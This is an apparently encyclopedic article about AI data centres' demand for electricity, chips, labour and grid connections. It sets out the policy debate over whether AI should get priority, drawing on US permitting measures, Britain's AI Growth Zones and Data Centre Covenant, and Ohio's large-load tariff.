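# AI's use of electricity, chips, labour and construction capacity, and whether it should have priority over other users

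## What a large AI data centre uses and how scarce supply is shared out

A data centre is a building or campus that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. Banks, shops and governments have relied on them for decades. The newest and largest serve artificial intelligence (AI) and hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. One of them, Microsoft's Fairwater, will draw more power than Los Angeles, according to *AI energy use*, a collection of measurements by the research group Epoch AI.

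To build and run large AI data centres, technology companies need electricity, grid connections, chips, engineers, electricians and construction firms. Housing developers and hospitals also wait for grid connections, makers of phones and laptops buy memory from the same factories as AI companies, and every household on a power system shares its costs. Where supply is short, some governments have given AI projects priority, others have put them behind homes and factories, and a few have temporarily stopped approving new sites. The dispute is partly about how much AI is worth compared with other uses of the same power, chips and labour, and partly about how much of these AI uses.

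### Power, energy and the busiest hour

Power is the rate at which a machine uses electricity, and energy is the total amount it uses over a period. Engineers measure the power of large sites in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A machine that draws 1 MW for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. The energy use of countries and industries is usually measured in terawatt-hours (TWh, a million MWh).

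The yearly total in TWh determines how much fuel a power system burns and how much carbon it emits, but it is of little use for judging whether the system can meet demand. Grids store only a small part of the electricity they carry, so supply has to match demand at every moment. Planners therefore size power plants and lines for the hour of highest demand, typically a hot summer evening or a cold winter morning. Firm capacity is capacity that is available at all hours, including the peak.

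In an invented region, power plants and lines can deliver 10 GW. Demand averages 6 GW but reaches 9.5 GW on the hottest evening of the year. A developer asks to connect a 1 GW data centre. Over the year, the unused capacity adds up to about 35 TWh, several times what the site could consume, but on the hottest evening only 0.5 GW is spare, half of what the site could draw. Either somebody builds another 0.5 GW of plant and wires to cover a few hours, or somebody goes without power during those hours. If the data centre volunteers to do so, the grid company can offer it a flexible (or non-firm) connection, on condition that it cuts its draw when the grid is short.

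Planners seldom know in advance how much electricity a new data centre will draw in the busiest hour. Operators install servers gradually and often request a bigger grid connection than they need at first, according to *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026). The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics and advises on policy. The load of AI servers can also swing repeatedly by more than half of their rated capacity in under a second, the IEA reports, which is one reason operators now install large batteries on site.

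### A site of one gigawatt

A data centre with a maximum draw of 1 GW would use about 7 TWh a year if it averaged 80% of that maximum (1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8). Running at full power all year would use 8.76 TWh, but no site does this. The world used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so one such site would account for roughly one four-thousandth of the total.

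Epoch AI has modelled a typical American site of this class using slightly different assumptions. In its model, the computers alone can draw 1 GW, cooling and other overhead add 14%, and the computers run at 71% of capacity on average. That comes to 7.1 TWh a year, so the estimate of 7 TWh does not depend on a single assumption about how heavily the computers are used.

A company that says "1 GW" may mean the power capacity of the computers or of the whole site, which is typically about 1.3 times as large. The difference matters especially for cost. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of computers, of which $30 billion is for computing hardware and $14 billion is for everything else, including the building shell, cooling plant, construction labour and land. The cost per gigawatt of the whole site is closer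 to $30 billion. The IEA estimates that the most advanced AI sites cost $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant of the same capacity.

For that money the owner gets about 400,000 AI chips. This count comes from *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025), a forum post that assigns 5,500 of Nvidia's GB200 server cabinets, with 72 chips in each, to a site with a total power of 1 GW. That is 2.5 kilowatts per chip. The chips themselves use only about 40% of this, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of power use in AI data centres. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, cooling and losses.

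The sites that Epoch AI tracks take between one and 3.6 years to reach 1 GW after construction starts. They need many workers during construction and far fewer afterwards. When Meta announced its Louisiana campus in December 2024, it expected 5,000 construction workers at the peak and 500 or more permanent jobs. The project has since grown well beyond 1 GW.

Electricity is a small part of the owner's costs. In Epoch AI's model, the site costs $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, with the purchase price of chips and buildings spread over their working lives. Power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour in the same model, so the site's 7.1 TWh comes to about $590 million a year, or about 7% of the total. That share falls below 5% if the chips last three years and rises above 8% if they last seven. In each case, doubling the electricity price would raise the site's yearly cost by less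 than a tenth. Households and aluminium smelters can't absorb a price rise as easily, which will matter wherever AI companies and other users bid for the same power.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. An older projection, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), extended earlier trends to 2030 and estimated that the leading machine would have two million chips, contain $200 billion of hardware and need 9 GW of power. The projection assumes that 9 GW will be available in one place.

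### How much electricity data centres use worldwide

The IEA estimates that the world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, and its central projection is about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world electricity demand. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their consumption grew by 17% that year, while total electricity demand grew by 3%. In November 2026, the agency's yearly *World Energy Outlook* gave a slightly higher projection of roughly 1,000 TWh by 2030 under its Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even those not yet in force, but leaves out pledges with no firm policy behind them (Evans, *IEA*, Carbon Brief, 2026). The two projections differ by about 5%, well within the uncertainty of either.

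The IEA bases these projections on past and expected server shipments, from which it estimates how much electricity the servers will use. Technology companies have announced a 75% increase in capital spending for 2026, but the agency has barely changed its central projection for 2030 because it judges that shortages of memory chips, transformers and grid connections will limit how many servers can go into service. For the same reason, it thinks its high case, in which people adopt AI faster and the shortages ease, will stay close to the central one for the next few years. Two lower cases allow for slower adoption and for more efficient models. The cases spread widely after 2030, and the agency sees more room for electricity use to exceed the central projection than to fall below it.

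Competition for power is mainly local, because data centres cluster together and tend to be near other users. Their 3% share of world electricity use is small, as is their part in the growth of world demand to 2030, which the IEA puts at slightly less than 10%. Electric cars, air conditioning and industry together add far more. But in the states, cities and regions that host the main clusters, data centres already use as much as 20% to 30% of all electricity, so a region can be short of power even when the world as a whole is not. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, shows that of 21 large AI data centres under construction in the United States, 19 are within 65 km of a city of at least 100,000 people.

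Only part of this electricity goes to AI, because data centres also store photographs, stream films, and process payments and email. The IEA counts a data centre as AI-focused if it has large numbers of servers with accelerators, which are chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Consumption at those sites rose by 50% in 2025 and, in the central projection, more than triples to about 465 TWh by 2030. In Kauf's figures, consumption at conventional sites grows by 40% over the same period. These figures imply that AI-focused sites used roughly 140 TWh in 2025, a little under a third of the total for all data centres, and would use about half of the total in 2030.

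That split is rough. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, comparable to the peak demand of New York State. Running at 71% for a full year, 30 GW would use about 187 TWh, a third more than the figure derived from the IEA. Part of the gap arises because companies installed much of that capacity during the year, and part may come from differences in definition. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) also describes how newer AI products rely on ordinary processors, storage and databases in the conventional cloud, so a count of AI-focused sites misses some of what AI uses. No official statistics settle the matter, and the companies that could settle it do not publish the breakdown. Any single figure for AI's electricity use is therefore an estimate with a margin of tens of TWh.

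### Less energy per task, more and heavier tasks

AI companies use electricity to train models and to run them. During training, thousands of chips work in sync for weeks or months, adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model performs well. Running a model to answer users' requests is called inference. Training can happen far from any customer, whereas much of inference serves people who are waiting for a reply. According to Epoch AI's data, the power needed to train the most advanced models was doubling every year as of 2025. Even so, the IEA finds that most of AI's energy consumption has already shifted from training to inference.

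A single request uses very little electricity. Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini model in 2025 at 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to keep a 10-watt bulb lit for about a minute and a half. OpenAI put an average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, reaches the same figure for very large models with a bottom-up estimate, and argues that public estimates often overlook how efficiently large systems operate. Google reported that its energy per prompt fell thirty-three-fold in the twelve months to May 2025, and the IEA estimates that the industry-wide figure is falling at least tenfold a year.

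Ordinary chatbot questions cannot account for the rise in data centres' total electricity use. The IEA calculates that if people sent 10 billion requests a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, and each used a generous 1 Wh, the yearly total would be under 4 TWh. That is less than 1% of what data centres use, and about half the consumption of the single 1 GW site described above.

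Heavier uses of AI take much more electricity than short text questions. The IEA compared the electricity that chips consume for different kinds of task. A short text answer took between 0.05 and 0.31 Wh, depending on the model, while an answer that required lengthy reasoning took 7.6 Wh. An agent, a system that carries out a job in several steps and calls on other software along the way, used 1.14 Wh without such reasoning and 50 Wh with it. A person who replaces ten short questions with one job for a reasoning agent may therefore use up to a hundred times as much electricity. The agent figures are scaled up from measurements of a single freely available model and assume four to six steps, so they show only the order of magnitude. Mytton adds that agents make energy per prompt a poor measure, because one instruction can set off a long chain of model calls, searches and checks.

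People also run more AI tasks when each one becomes cheaper. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. According to the IEA, the major AI providers reported three times as many active users and five times as much revenue over the past year. Efficiency gains have kept electricity use growing far more slowly than AI use, but it is still growing. No company that publishes its energy per prompt also publishes how it will divide future capacity between training, video, agents and other uses, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the planned building serves existing demand and how much is a bet on future demand.

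### Price, queue, rank and ban

There are four basic ways to share out something scarce.

A seller can let the price rise until enough buyers drop out. AI chips and memory are mostly sold this way, though the largest buyers sign contracts years ahead. High prices encourage new supply, and no official has to judge whose need is greater. But willingness to pay reflects wealth as well as need. An AI company can outbid almost anyone for power because electricity is about 7% of its costs.

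A supplier can keep the price fixed and serve applicants in order of arrival. This rule is easy to run and most people find it fair. But what an applicant will do with the supply doesn't affect its place in the queue, so a hospital that applies on Tuesday waits behind a warehouse that applied on Monday.

An authority can rank users by category or reserve a quota for some of them. Grid operators rank users in emergencies, when they cut off whole districts but try to spare hospitals. Ranking can account for benefits that allocation by price or application date would miss. But it requires officials to know what each use is worth, and it gives every applicant a reason to lobby for a better category.

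The authority can also refuse one class of user outright. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and later reopened with a call for 200 MW of projects. In the Canadian province of Alberta, developers asked for 16 GW, more than the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily capped new connections at 1.2 GW instead of banning them. A ban is quick and easy for officials to impose, but it stops good projects along with bad ones, and the developer may build somewhere else.

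In many places the price of electricity changes by the hour, but charges for using the wires are regulated. Two rival sets of power lines down the same street would be wasteful, so one company usually owns the network in an area and the state regulates it as a monopoly. A regulator sets its charges to cover its costs plus a reasonable return, and generally requires it to treat similar customers alike. These rules protect customers who cannot switch to another network, but they also rule out two of the four methods, because the company may not auction the last 100 MW at a substation or favour particular customers. It therefore allocates capacity by date of application, using a connection queue, which is the list of projects that have applied to join the grid and are waiting.

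The wait is longer because the grid operator must first study whether the network can safely absorb a large project and which upgrades it would require, as the IEA describes. The same regulatory system also handles new power plants. An early place in the queue is valuable and has often cost little, so developers file speculative requests for projects that they may never build or have proposed in several places at once. In Texas, requests now total more than twice the state's record demand. Grid operators have responded by adding the other methods to the queue. Some ask for larger deposits, which brings back an element of price, and some connect whichever project is ready first. Others offer flexible connections or give faster treatment to projects that help the grid, which is a mild form of ranking.

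### What it means to take something from someone else

In economics, the opportunity cost of supplying a scarce input to a data centre is the value of that input's best alternative use. Crowding out happens when one buyer's demand leaves others with less of the input or makes them pay more for it.

Suppose a substation has 100 MW to spare and a data centre applies for all of it. A hospital extension, a housing estate and a factory have also applied, and together they need the same 100 MW. If the data centre gets the capacity, it crowds out the other three, which must wait, shrink their plans or pay more to connect elsewhere. Say the capacity would be worth $50 million a year to society if the data centre used it and $30 million a year if the other three did. The opportunity cost of choosing the data centre is then $30 million a year, and society comes out $20 million a year ahead, although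 the hospital is still waiting. If the two values were reversed, the same decision would waste $20 million a year.

A decision that crowds out other users can therefore still be right. Heavy use also does not always crowd anyone out. If nobody else had applied, the data centre could have taken the whole 100 MW without displacing another user. If the grid company can install another transformer within two years, the other three projects are delayed by at most two years but can still go ahead. Most of the disagreement over AI's use of resources is about the two values, which nobody can observe directly, and how fast supply can grow.

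People hold four main positions on whether AI should have priority over other users. Supporters of priority want governments to serve AI data centres first, because they expect the economic and strategic gains to exceed what other users lose by waiting. Supporters of equal treatment would neither favour nor penalise AI, provided data centre operators pay all the costs they cause. A third group would deprioritise AI, serving its data centres after homes, hospitals and other industries whenever an input is scarce. Supporters of a pause would stop approving new data centres until governments have the rules or supply to cope with them.

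## The case for giving AI priority

The American and British governments and leading AI companies want to move AI data centres, or a chosen group of them, ahead of other projects. They start from the idea that AI, like electricity or steel, is an input to the work of other industries, laboratories and armed forces, so a shortage of it would hold all of them back. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, argues in *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026) that AI is becoming integral to the National Health Service, defence and other critical services, so the country cannot rely entirely on data centres overseas.

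Timing matters to the case for priority because an early lead in AI could reinforce itself. A country with more computing capacity can train better models sooner, and its companies can then win customers abroad and spend the revenue on more data centres. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes AI as a race and says the country with the largest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards and reap broad economic and military benefits". The British Treasury puts less weight on winning and presents domestic capacity as insurance, which would give the country more options if computing capacity became scarce worldwide.

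Supporters of priority point to grid connections as the main obstacle to building early. Developers can build a large AI site in a few years, but some British projects face waits of up to 15 years for a connection, according to IT Pro's *UK government to prioritize data center grid access*. Companies cannot sensibly store chips while they wait for power, because better ones would come out in the meantime. Koopman (2026), in *Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls*, reports that Microsoft withdrew from a planned AI data centre in Essex after delays in securing power threatened the timetable.

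Supporters also blame the queue for grid connections. The UK government's consultation paper *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (March 2026) argues that vital projects should not be left "stuck behind non-viable or less-developed projects". It treats the large number of speculative requests as a market failure and concludes that the state should decide which projects matter most and move them to the front.

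That last step needs more support than it usually gets. If the problem is speculative requests, a regulator can demand larger deposits and remove projects that make no progress, which would help a hospital as much as a data centre. Officials only have to choose between AI and other users when two genuine projects need the same capacity, so the case for priority depends on whether AI should come first in that situation.

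AI companies have made the argument on a larger scale. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, wrote to the White House in October 2025 urging the United States to add 100 GW of generating capacity a year. It noted that China added 429 GW in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, estimated in *Build AI in America* (2025) that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. Both companies would gain from the policies they recommend, which is a reason to check their forecasts, though the forecasts may still be right. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* calls for grid connection reform that "delivers for AI data centres" and for planning rules that speed up their construction.

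### Permits and federal land in the United States

The federal government has concentrated on permits and land, because utilities, regional grid operators and states make most decisions about who connects to the American grid. In the Action Plan, the administration proposed exempting more data centre work from detailed environmental review, extending a federal scheme that sets and tracks permit deadlines, and opening federal land to data centres and the power plants that serve them.

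President Trump signed an executive order on permitting the same day. It covers data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power for AI, along with the power lines, plants and equipment that supply them. The order directs agencies to look for existing exemptions from environmental review that could apply to these projects, and to presume that a federal grant or loan covering less than half of a project's cost does not by itself trigger a review. It also provides for financial support and directs the departments that manage federal land to make suitable sites available.

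The use of federal land began under President Biden, who in January 2025 ordered the energy and defence departments to look for sites where companies could build AI data centres at their own expense and with new clean power. Trump's order revoked Biden's but kept the idea of leasing land. By then the Department of Energy had named 16 candidate sites and aimed to have data centres operating by the end of 2027. In July 2025 it chose four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It then invited proposals from developers, who still had to find finance, power and customers.

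These measures are a mild form of priority. A data centre that gets its permit a year sooner, on unused land and with its own power plant, does not push a factory or a housing estate down the queue for a grid connection, but it still competes with them for turbines, transformers and electricians. The federal proceeding on how large loads connect to the grid could affect other users more directly.

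### Growth zones and a list of strategic projects in Britain

Britain has chosen the more direct route of changing who connects first. The government has designated five AI Growth Zones, which are places able to support data centres of more than 500 MW, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). Companies that build there will get faster grid connections and lower energy bills. Burges Salmon's *Data centres AI Growth Zones in planning change on the horizon* lists the first zones as Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales and the North East of England. Scotland also has one. The government hopes the programme will bring in up to £100 billion of investment and more than 10,000 jobs, according to Mondaq's *AI Growth Zones in the UK to promote AI data centre investment*.

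An AI growth zone is of little use without power. In *Delivering AI Growth Zones*, published in November 2025, UK ministers complained that the grid connection system "does not reflect national demand priorities" and promised to let the zones take over capacity that other projects gave up. The March 2026 consultation set out how this would work.

In Britain, network companies own the electricity wires, the National Energy System Operator (NESO) balances supply and demand and manages the queue to connect to the high-voltage network, and Ofgem regulates them all. NESO could already give special treatment to some projects, such as those critical to security of supply, but it could not favour particular electricity users on the grounds that ministers considered them important. The government proposed to publish a list of strategic projects, using powers from the Planning and Infrastructure Act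 2025, and to require NESO to treat every listed project as if NESO had chosen it for special treatment.

Under the British policy, NESO could give a listed AI project capacity that another project had released, hold future capacity for it, or rank it above others when deciding on a group of applications together. The list would also be open to factories, electric vehicle charging hubs and other users. Ordinary data centres would face stricter entry requirements than anyone else, possibly including a commitment fee.

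### How capacity would change hands

In the first of the consultation's four invented examples, Project X is a 200 MW AI data centre with an offer to connect in 2033, but its developer wants to connect in 2029. Two ordinary data centres are ahead of it at the same substation, one of 200 MW due in 2029 and one of 100 MW due in 2031. The larger one drops out. Under the existing rules, NESO would offer its capacity to the smaller one, and Project X would connect in two halves, in 2031 and 2033. Under the new rules, NESO would keep the capacity for Project X and invite its developer to reapply, so that all 200 MW could connect in 2029. The smaller data centre would still connect in 2031.

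It would lose only the chance to move up, which makes this an attractive example for the government. But on the dates given, the existing rules would leave 100 MW of the released capacity without a user from 2029 to 2031. Part of the benefit comes from filling that gap, which NESO could do by matching projects to capacity by size, whether or not they were strategic.

In the second example, a port wants 50 MW in 2036, when its equipment is due for replacement. NESO has offered it a connection in 2040. When a 60 MW data centre with a 2036 connection date leaves the queue, the port gets the capacity ahead of the next projects in line. Without the earlier date, the port would have to buy another generation of fossil-fuelled equipment and keep it until 2046.

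In the third example, a green steel plant needs 100 MW by 2033. Seven projects, including the plant, are applying for capacity in the same area, and the network can take only three of them before new lines are ready in 2038. The steel plant ranks fifth because of when its developer secured the land, so it would have to wait until 2038. Once it is on the list, NESO can rank it first and connect it in 2033. The UK government does not discuss the effect on the project that would have been third, which drops to fourth and is connected five years later.

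The last example is a reservation. Officials know of a developer with credible plans for a large AI data centre, but the developer has no land and has not applied for a connection. The government announces that it intends to create a growth zone in the area, and NESO reserves 500 MW there for 2034 under a placeholder name. The network company starts the work, and NESO guarantees the cost. In 2028 the developer buys the land and takes over the connection agreement and the liabilities.

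Here the government would exempt a project it favours from the proof of land rights that other applicants must provide to show they are serious. If the developer never arrives, the network company will have prepared for a customer that doesn't exist, and no private investor will have agreed to pay for the work. A reservation can still make sense, because lines take years to build and work has to start before every detail is settled. But it moves the risk of a bad forecast from the developer to the public.

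Priority does not guarantee an earlier connection date either. The released capacity has to be close to the strategic project and suit its needs, and the network company has to be able to bring its own construction forward. Ofgem's *Connect Update* (2026) describes the time it takes to build networks and power plants as "a key source of delay", and changing the order of the queue does not shorten that time. The government expected modest effects at first, and it did not quantify the gain from earlier data centres or the cost to projects that would have to wait longer.

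### What ministers decided in October 2026

The government had still not responded in July, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. In October the chancellor, John Healey, announced the Data Centre Covenant alongside the Budget. The government called the covenant a "clear offer" of faster delivery in return for responsible development, as quoted in Woollacott's *Data Centre Covenant* (2026).

Ministers kept the plan to reserve and reallocate connections and added to it, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026). A Ministerial Control Centre, chaired by the minister for AI, will oversee support for strategic sites and help them take over connection contracts that other data centres hold for dates before 2030. "Exceptionally strategic" projects may also generate power on site until their grid connection is ready, if no other measure can secure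 capacity in time.

Transferring contracts may be the fastest of these measures, because it uses existing places. But if current holders are allowed to charge for their contracts, developers who made speculative requests early will profit from the shortage they helped to create.

In return, a strategic data centre must pass tests on energy costs, local investment, the environment, jobs and security. New sites should have a power usage effectiveness of 1.3 or lower, so cooling and other overhead may add up to 30% to the electricity that the computers use. This looks easier to meet than some of the other requirements, since overhead adds only 14% in Epoch AI's model of a typical American site. The security test is more demanding, because operators must provide secure and reliable computing for the NHS and other public services, and take part in government exercises on which services to keep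 running in an emergency.

For all other data centres the tests are voluntary. Kat Jones, who coordinates campaigns against data centres in Scotland, told Alexander (2026) that the covenant was "completely lacking in teeth". A government spokesperson replied that ministers expected data centres to use clean British power, with exceptions only in extremely limited circumstances. Faster access to the grid is a strong incentive to comply, but only for companies that might be classed as strategic, and the government has not yet defined that term.

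### Whether a race justifies every gigawatt

The Treasury estimates that Britain will need 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. Britain's data centres of all kinds have about 2 GW today, according to Clark and colleagues. A source at NESO, the grid operator, told Alexander that its long-term scenarios have 4 to 6 GW of data centres of all kinds connected by 2030. The government is aiming at or above the top of that range.

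Arguments from national competition can show that a country needs a lot of computing capacity, but they are much less useful for judging the value of one more gigawatt. The insurance argument is strongest for the capacity that hospitals, the armed forces and emergency services would need in a crisis. It weakens as capacity grows, because more of it goes to routine office work or video generation, for which British customers could rent computers abroad at little risk.

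The race argument has a different weakness. If the benefit comes from being ahead of a rival, an extra gigawatt helps only until the rival adds one too. Both countries have then used more power, and neither has gained on the other. Supporters can answer that if only one country stopped building, it would fall behind, and that data centres, unlike missiles, do useful work even when the rival has as many. Both replies are fair, but the second makes the case for priority depend on how useful the work is, so AI has to compete with the port and the steel plant on the same terms.

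British demand may also be too small to fill the planned sites. Koopman describes an analysis by the research group Science Works, which found that only 13% of planned capacity is under construction and more than two-fifths has no announced tenant. Will Stone, who contributed to the analysis, said that demand for computing in Britain "might be low too". But the queue could equally explain the missing tenants, since few companies will sign for a building with no firm date for its power.

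The price of electricity may be another obstacle. Clark and colleagues cite a finding by the Social Market Foundation, a think tank, that powering a data centre costs four times as much in Britain as in the United States. In Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, paying four times as much for electricity would raise the total yearly cost by about a fifth. A better place in the queue does not lower that price, which is one reason the government also offers growth zones a discount on their power.

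### Whether governments can pick the right projects

The March consultation describes how officials have chosen projects for an existing support service. A government department or regional mayor must sponsor each project. Officials then score it from 1 to 4 on economic criteria, such as capital investment, long-term jobs and whether it belongs to a favoured industry, or on its contribution to social goals. They can add points for national security. At the time, the government was still working out how to adapt this method for the strategic list. CMS's *Spring 2026 update on further Demand Connection Reform for Data Centres* (2026) concludes that data centres in AI Growth Zones will always qualify as strategic.

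None of these criteria compares a project's benefits with the megawatts it would use, although megawatts are the scarce resource. Scoring capital investment favours data centres, which are among the most expensive buildings in the world, but scoring jobs counts against them. A £10 billion campus at Blyth in Northumberland should create 400 permanent jobs on site, according to Clark and colleagues, or one for every £25 million. The result therefore depends heavily on how officials weigh investment against jobs.

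The growth zone in the North East shows how hard it is to judge a project from its headline figures. The government said in September 2025 that the zone was set to attract up to £20 billion. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) reports that nobody had committed the money, which the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption learned from a freedom of information request. The figure was officials' estimate of the investment needed to use the site's electricity supply. Ten large data centres in the region had also received planning permission six months before the announcement, so the zone may have added little. EuropeanPowell advised on the group's report and is not neutral, but the account of the £20 billion comes from the department's own answer to the request.

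Ministers would also face fewer checks than NESO does. When NESO wants to give a project special status, it has to consult the public for at least 28 days and submit its decision to Ofgem, which can reject it. Under the draft rules in the consultation, ministers could choose a project without doing either, though they would have to name it before applications closed and explain how it fitted a published strategy. HSF Kramer expects that a place on the ministers' list could become critical to whether a new data centre gets a connection, which gives developers a strong reason to lobby for one. Businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministerial meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026, according to EuropeanPowell.

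The best reply is that the existing queue also picks winners, and does so without regard to need. In the steel example, the plant was fifth because of when its developer secured land, which has no bearing on whether the country needs steel. The government has also ranked projects before. Its recent reform of the queue for power plants and storage pushed back more than 300 GW of projects that exceeded what its energy plans required. Choosing among AI projects is harder, because officials can estimate how much wind power the country will need in 2035 far better than how much computing it will need.

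Auctioning capacity would mean ministers did not have to choose who gets it. The government asked for views on the idea, and Ofgem has acknowledged concerns that it could favour the richest developers over those whose projects are most useful or closest to ready. AI companies would probably win most of the bidding, but they would at least have to pay for priority.

### Which data centres are strategic

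Governments justify giving AI priority by citing defence, scientific discovery and control over the most advanced models, but their rules cover a much wider range of sites. Trump's permitting order applies to inference as well as training. A data centre that meets the order's 100 MW threshold costs about $3 billion at the prices given earlier, so nearly every large AI site would qualify. In Britain, ministers have promised special treatment for "strategic" and "exceptionally strategic" data centres but have not yet distinguished them from other data centres.

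If priority were defined narrowly, it would cover only a handful of sites. Anthropic expected in 2025 that training a single advanced model would take 5 GW by 2028, and only a few companies could build on that scale. A government could also steer training sites to places with spare power, since they don't need to be near customers. Alexander reports that Fintan Slye, the head of NESO, has invited large data centres to Scotland, where wind farms often generate more than the network can carry, and said that this would help the system. Giving AI priority there might take little or nothing from other users.

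Supporters of a broad definition answer that a trained model is worth nothing until people can run it. Most of AI's energy already goes to inference, and a country that hosted the training but had too little inference capacity for its own hospitals and companies would miss much of the economic gain. This is a good reason to want plenty of capacity, but it does not make every inference site strategic. A data centre in Northumberland may rent all its computers to a foreign company whose customers live elsewhere. Although British law would apply to the building, the NHS would have no claim on the computers without a contract. The covenant's security test would require strategic sites to provide such access, so their priority would depend on a service that the public can check it is receiving.

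## The case for equal treatment, with AI paying its full costs

Supporters of equal treatment doubt that ministers can judge whether a steel plant or an AI data centre should get a substation's last 100 MW. The power's value to each depends on its customers, plans and alternatives, and most of that information stays inside the company. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that many people each hold a small part of this kind of knowledge, and that prices let them act on it without reporting it to a planner. On this view, a regulator should work out what each customer costs the power system and let customers decide what the power is worth to them. Any customer who covers that cost can connect, whether they train AI models or smelt aluminium.

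The cost of serving a new customer includes the power plants and wires that the customer makes necessary, and the risk that the customer leaves early. A grid company may spend $200 million on a substation and recover the money over 40 years, so if a data centre closes after five, other customers must pay most of the bill. Charging other customers for part of the cost of serving a new one is called cost shifting.

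American regulators already accept much of this idea. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees long-distance power lines and wholesale electricity sales, has long followed a principle called cost causation. According to the National Law Review, this means that the customers who cause a cost and benefit from it should pay it.

### When paying the full cost is enough

Suppose a data centre pays for a new power plant and new lines, and both are ready on the day it opens. Other customers' bills and reliability then stay the same. Nobody needs to know whether the site will search for new drugs or generate advertisements, because its owner bears the loss if the work turns out to be worthless. This is the main advantage of full-cost pricing over a ministerial list of priority uses. But it depends on the data centre being charged for all the costs it imposes, and on supply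 growing in time to meet its demand.

An ordinary electricity bill can be less than the full cost of supplying a new user, because utilities average old and new costs. In a hypothetical region, customers use 63 TWh a year from old plants that cost $50 per MWh. A new 1 GW data centre uses another 7 TWh a year, which must come from a new plant at $90 per MWh. If the utility charges everybody the average cost, the price rises to $54 per MWh. The data centre then pays $36 per MWh less than its supply costs, or $252 million a year, and the other customers cover that amount by paying an extra $4 per MWh.

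Charging the data centre $90 solves that problem but raises a question of fairness, because a housing estate that opens in the same month also needs new supply, yet its residents would pay the average. Equal treatment can mean that customers pay the same price for the same service, or that each pays its own costs. When new supply costs more than old, a regulator can't do both. Under most of the schemes below, very large customers pay their own costs and everyone else pays an average price.

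Power plants also take years to build, even when the money is available. If a data centre opens in 2028 and the plant it is paying for opens in 2031, more customers share the existing supply for three years. Owners of existing plants profit from high prices in those years, and some customers may still have to go without power on the hottest evening. A pricing scheme therefore needs a rule about who waits or who cuts back first.

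A data centre can pay all its bills without covering the harm its carbon emissions do to other people. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, so if each tonne does $100 of harm, a data centre that runs on gas leaves others with about $40 of damage per MWh. A carbon tax would charge all polluters for this harm, which fits equal treatment better than a special rule for data centres.

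### Ohio's tariff for data centres

A large-load tariff is a set of special terms for very large customers, such as long contracts, deposits and minimum payments. Ohio's largest electricity utility, AEP Ohio, has one of the best-documented examples. In March 2023 it stopped signing up new data centres so that it could study the effect of an expected 30 GW of extra demand, about three times the peak demand of all its existing customers. In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025) approved a tariff for data centres and told the utility to lift its moratorium.

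The law firm Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff for AEP Ohio's Data Center* lists the terms for data centres that add more than 25 MW. The customer reserves capacity and pays each month for up to 85% of it, even if it uses less. The earlier minimum was 65%. The contract allows up to four years for the site to reach full use and then runs for at least eight more. A developer that reserves 100 MW but never needs more than 40 MW could therefore pay for 85 MW until the contract ends.

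A customer saves little by leaving early. It can end its contract only after five years of full service, and must then pay a fee equal to three years of minimum charges. The shortest contract has exactly three years left by then, so the fee equals the minimum charges the customer would have owed anyway. A developer that cancels its project, or delays it by more than a year, must repay all of the utility's construction costs. Customers do have some flexibility, since they can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of their capacity to someone else, or reserve less at the start and run their own generators.

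The queue quickly shrank by 81% from its original 30 GW. According to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026), developers with about 13 GW of projects paid for an engineering study, and those with 5.6 GW signed contracts once they saw the full obligations. *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* (Tomich, 2026) reports that supporters credit the new rules with more accurate forecasts, and that the utility's staff see the tariff as a way to separate real projects from "tire kickers".

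The demand the tariff removed is harder to estimate, because much of the 30 GW may never have existed. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association, which represents other large power users, says that figure was only ever a claim made to the media. AEP Ohio had signed 12.2 GW of contracts before the tariff, so it still has almost 18 GW on its books, far more than its current peak demand. In September 2025 its parent company, AEP (2025), forecast 11.1 GW of new Ohio data centre demand, based on the projects that had asked for a study. Developers later signed for about half of that.

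PJM, the regional grid operator for 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C., runs a capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. If PJM forecasts too much demand, customers pay now for plants they may not need.

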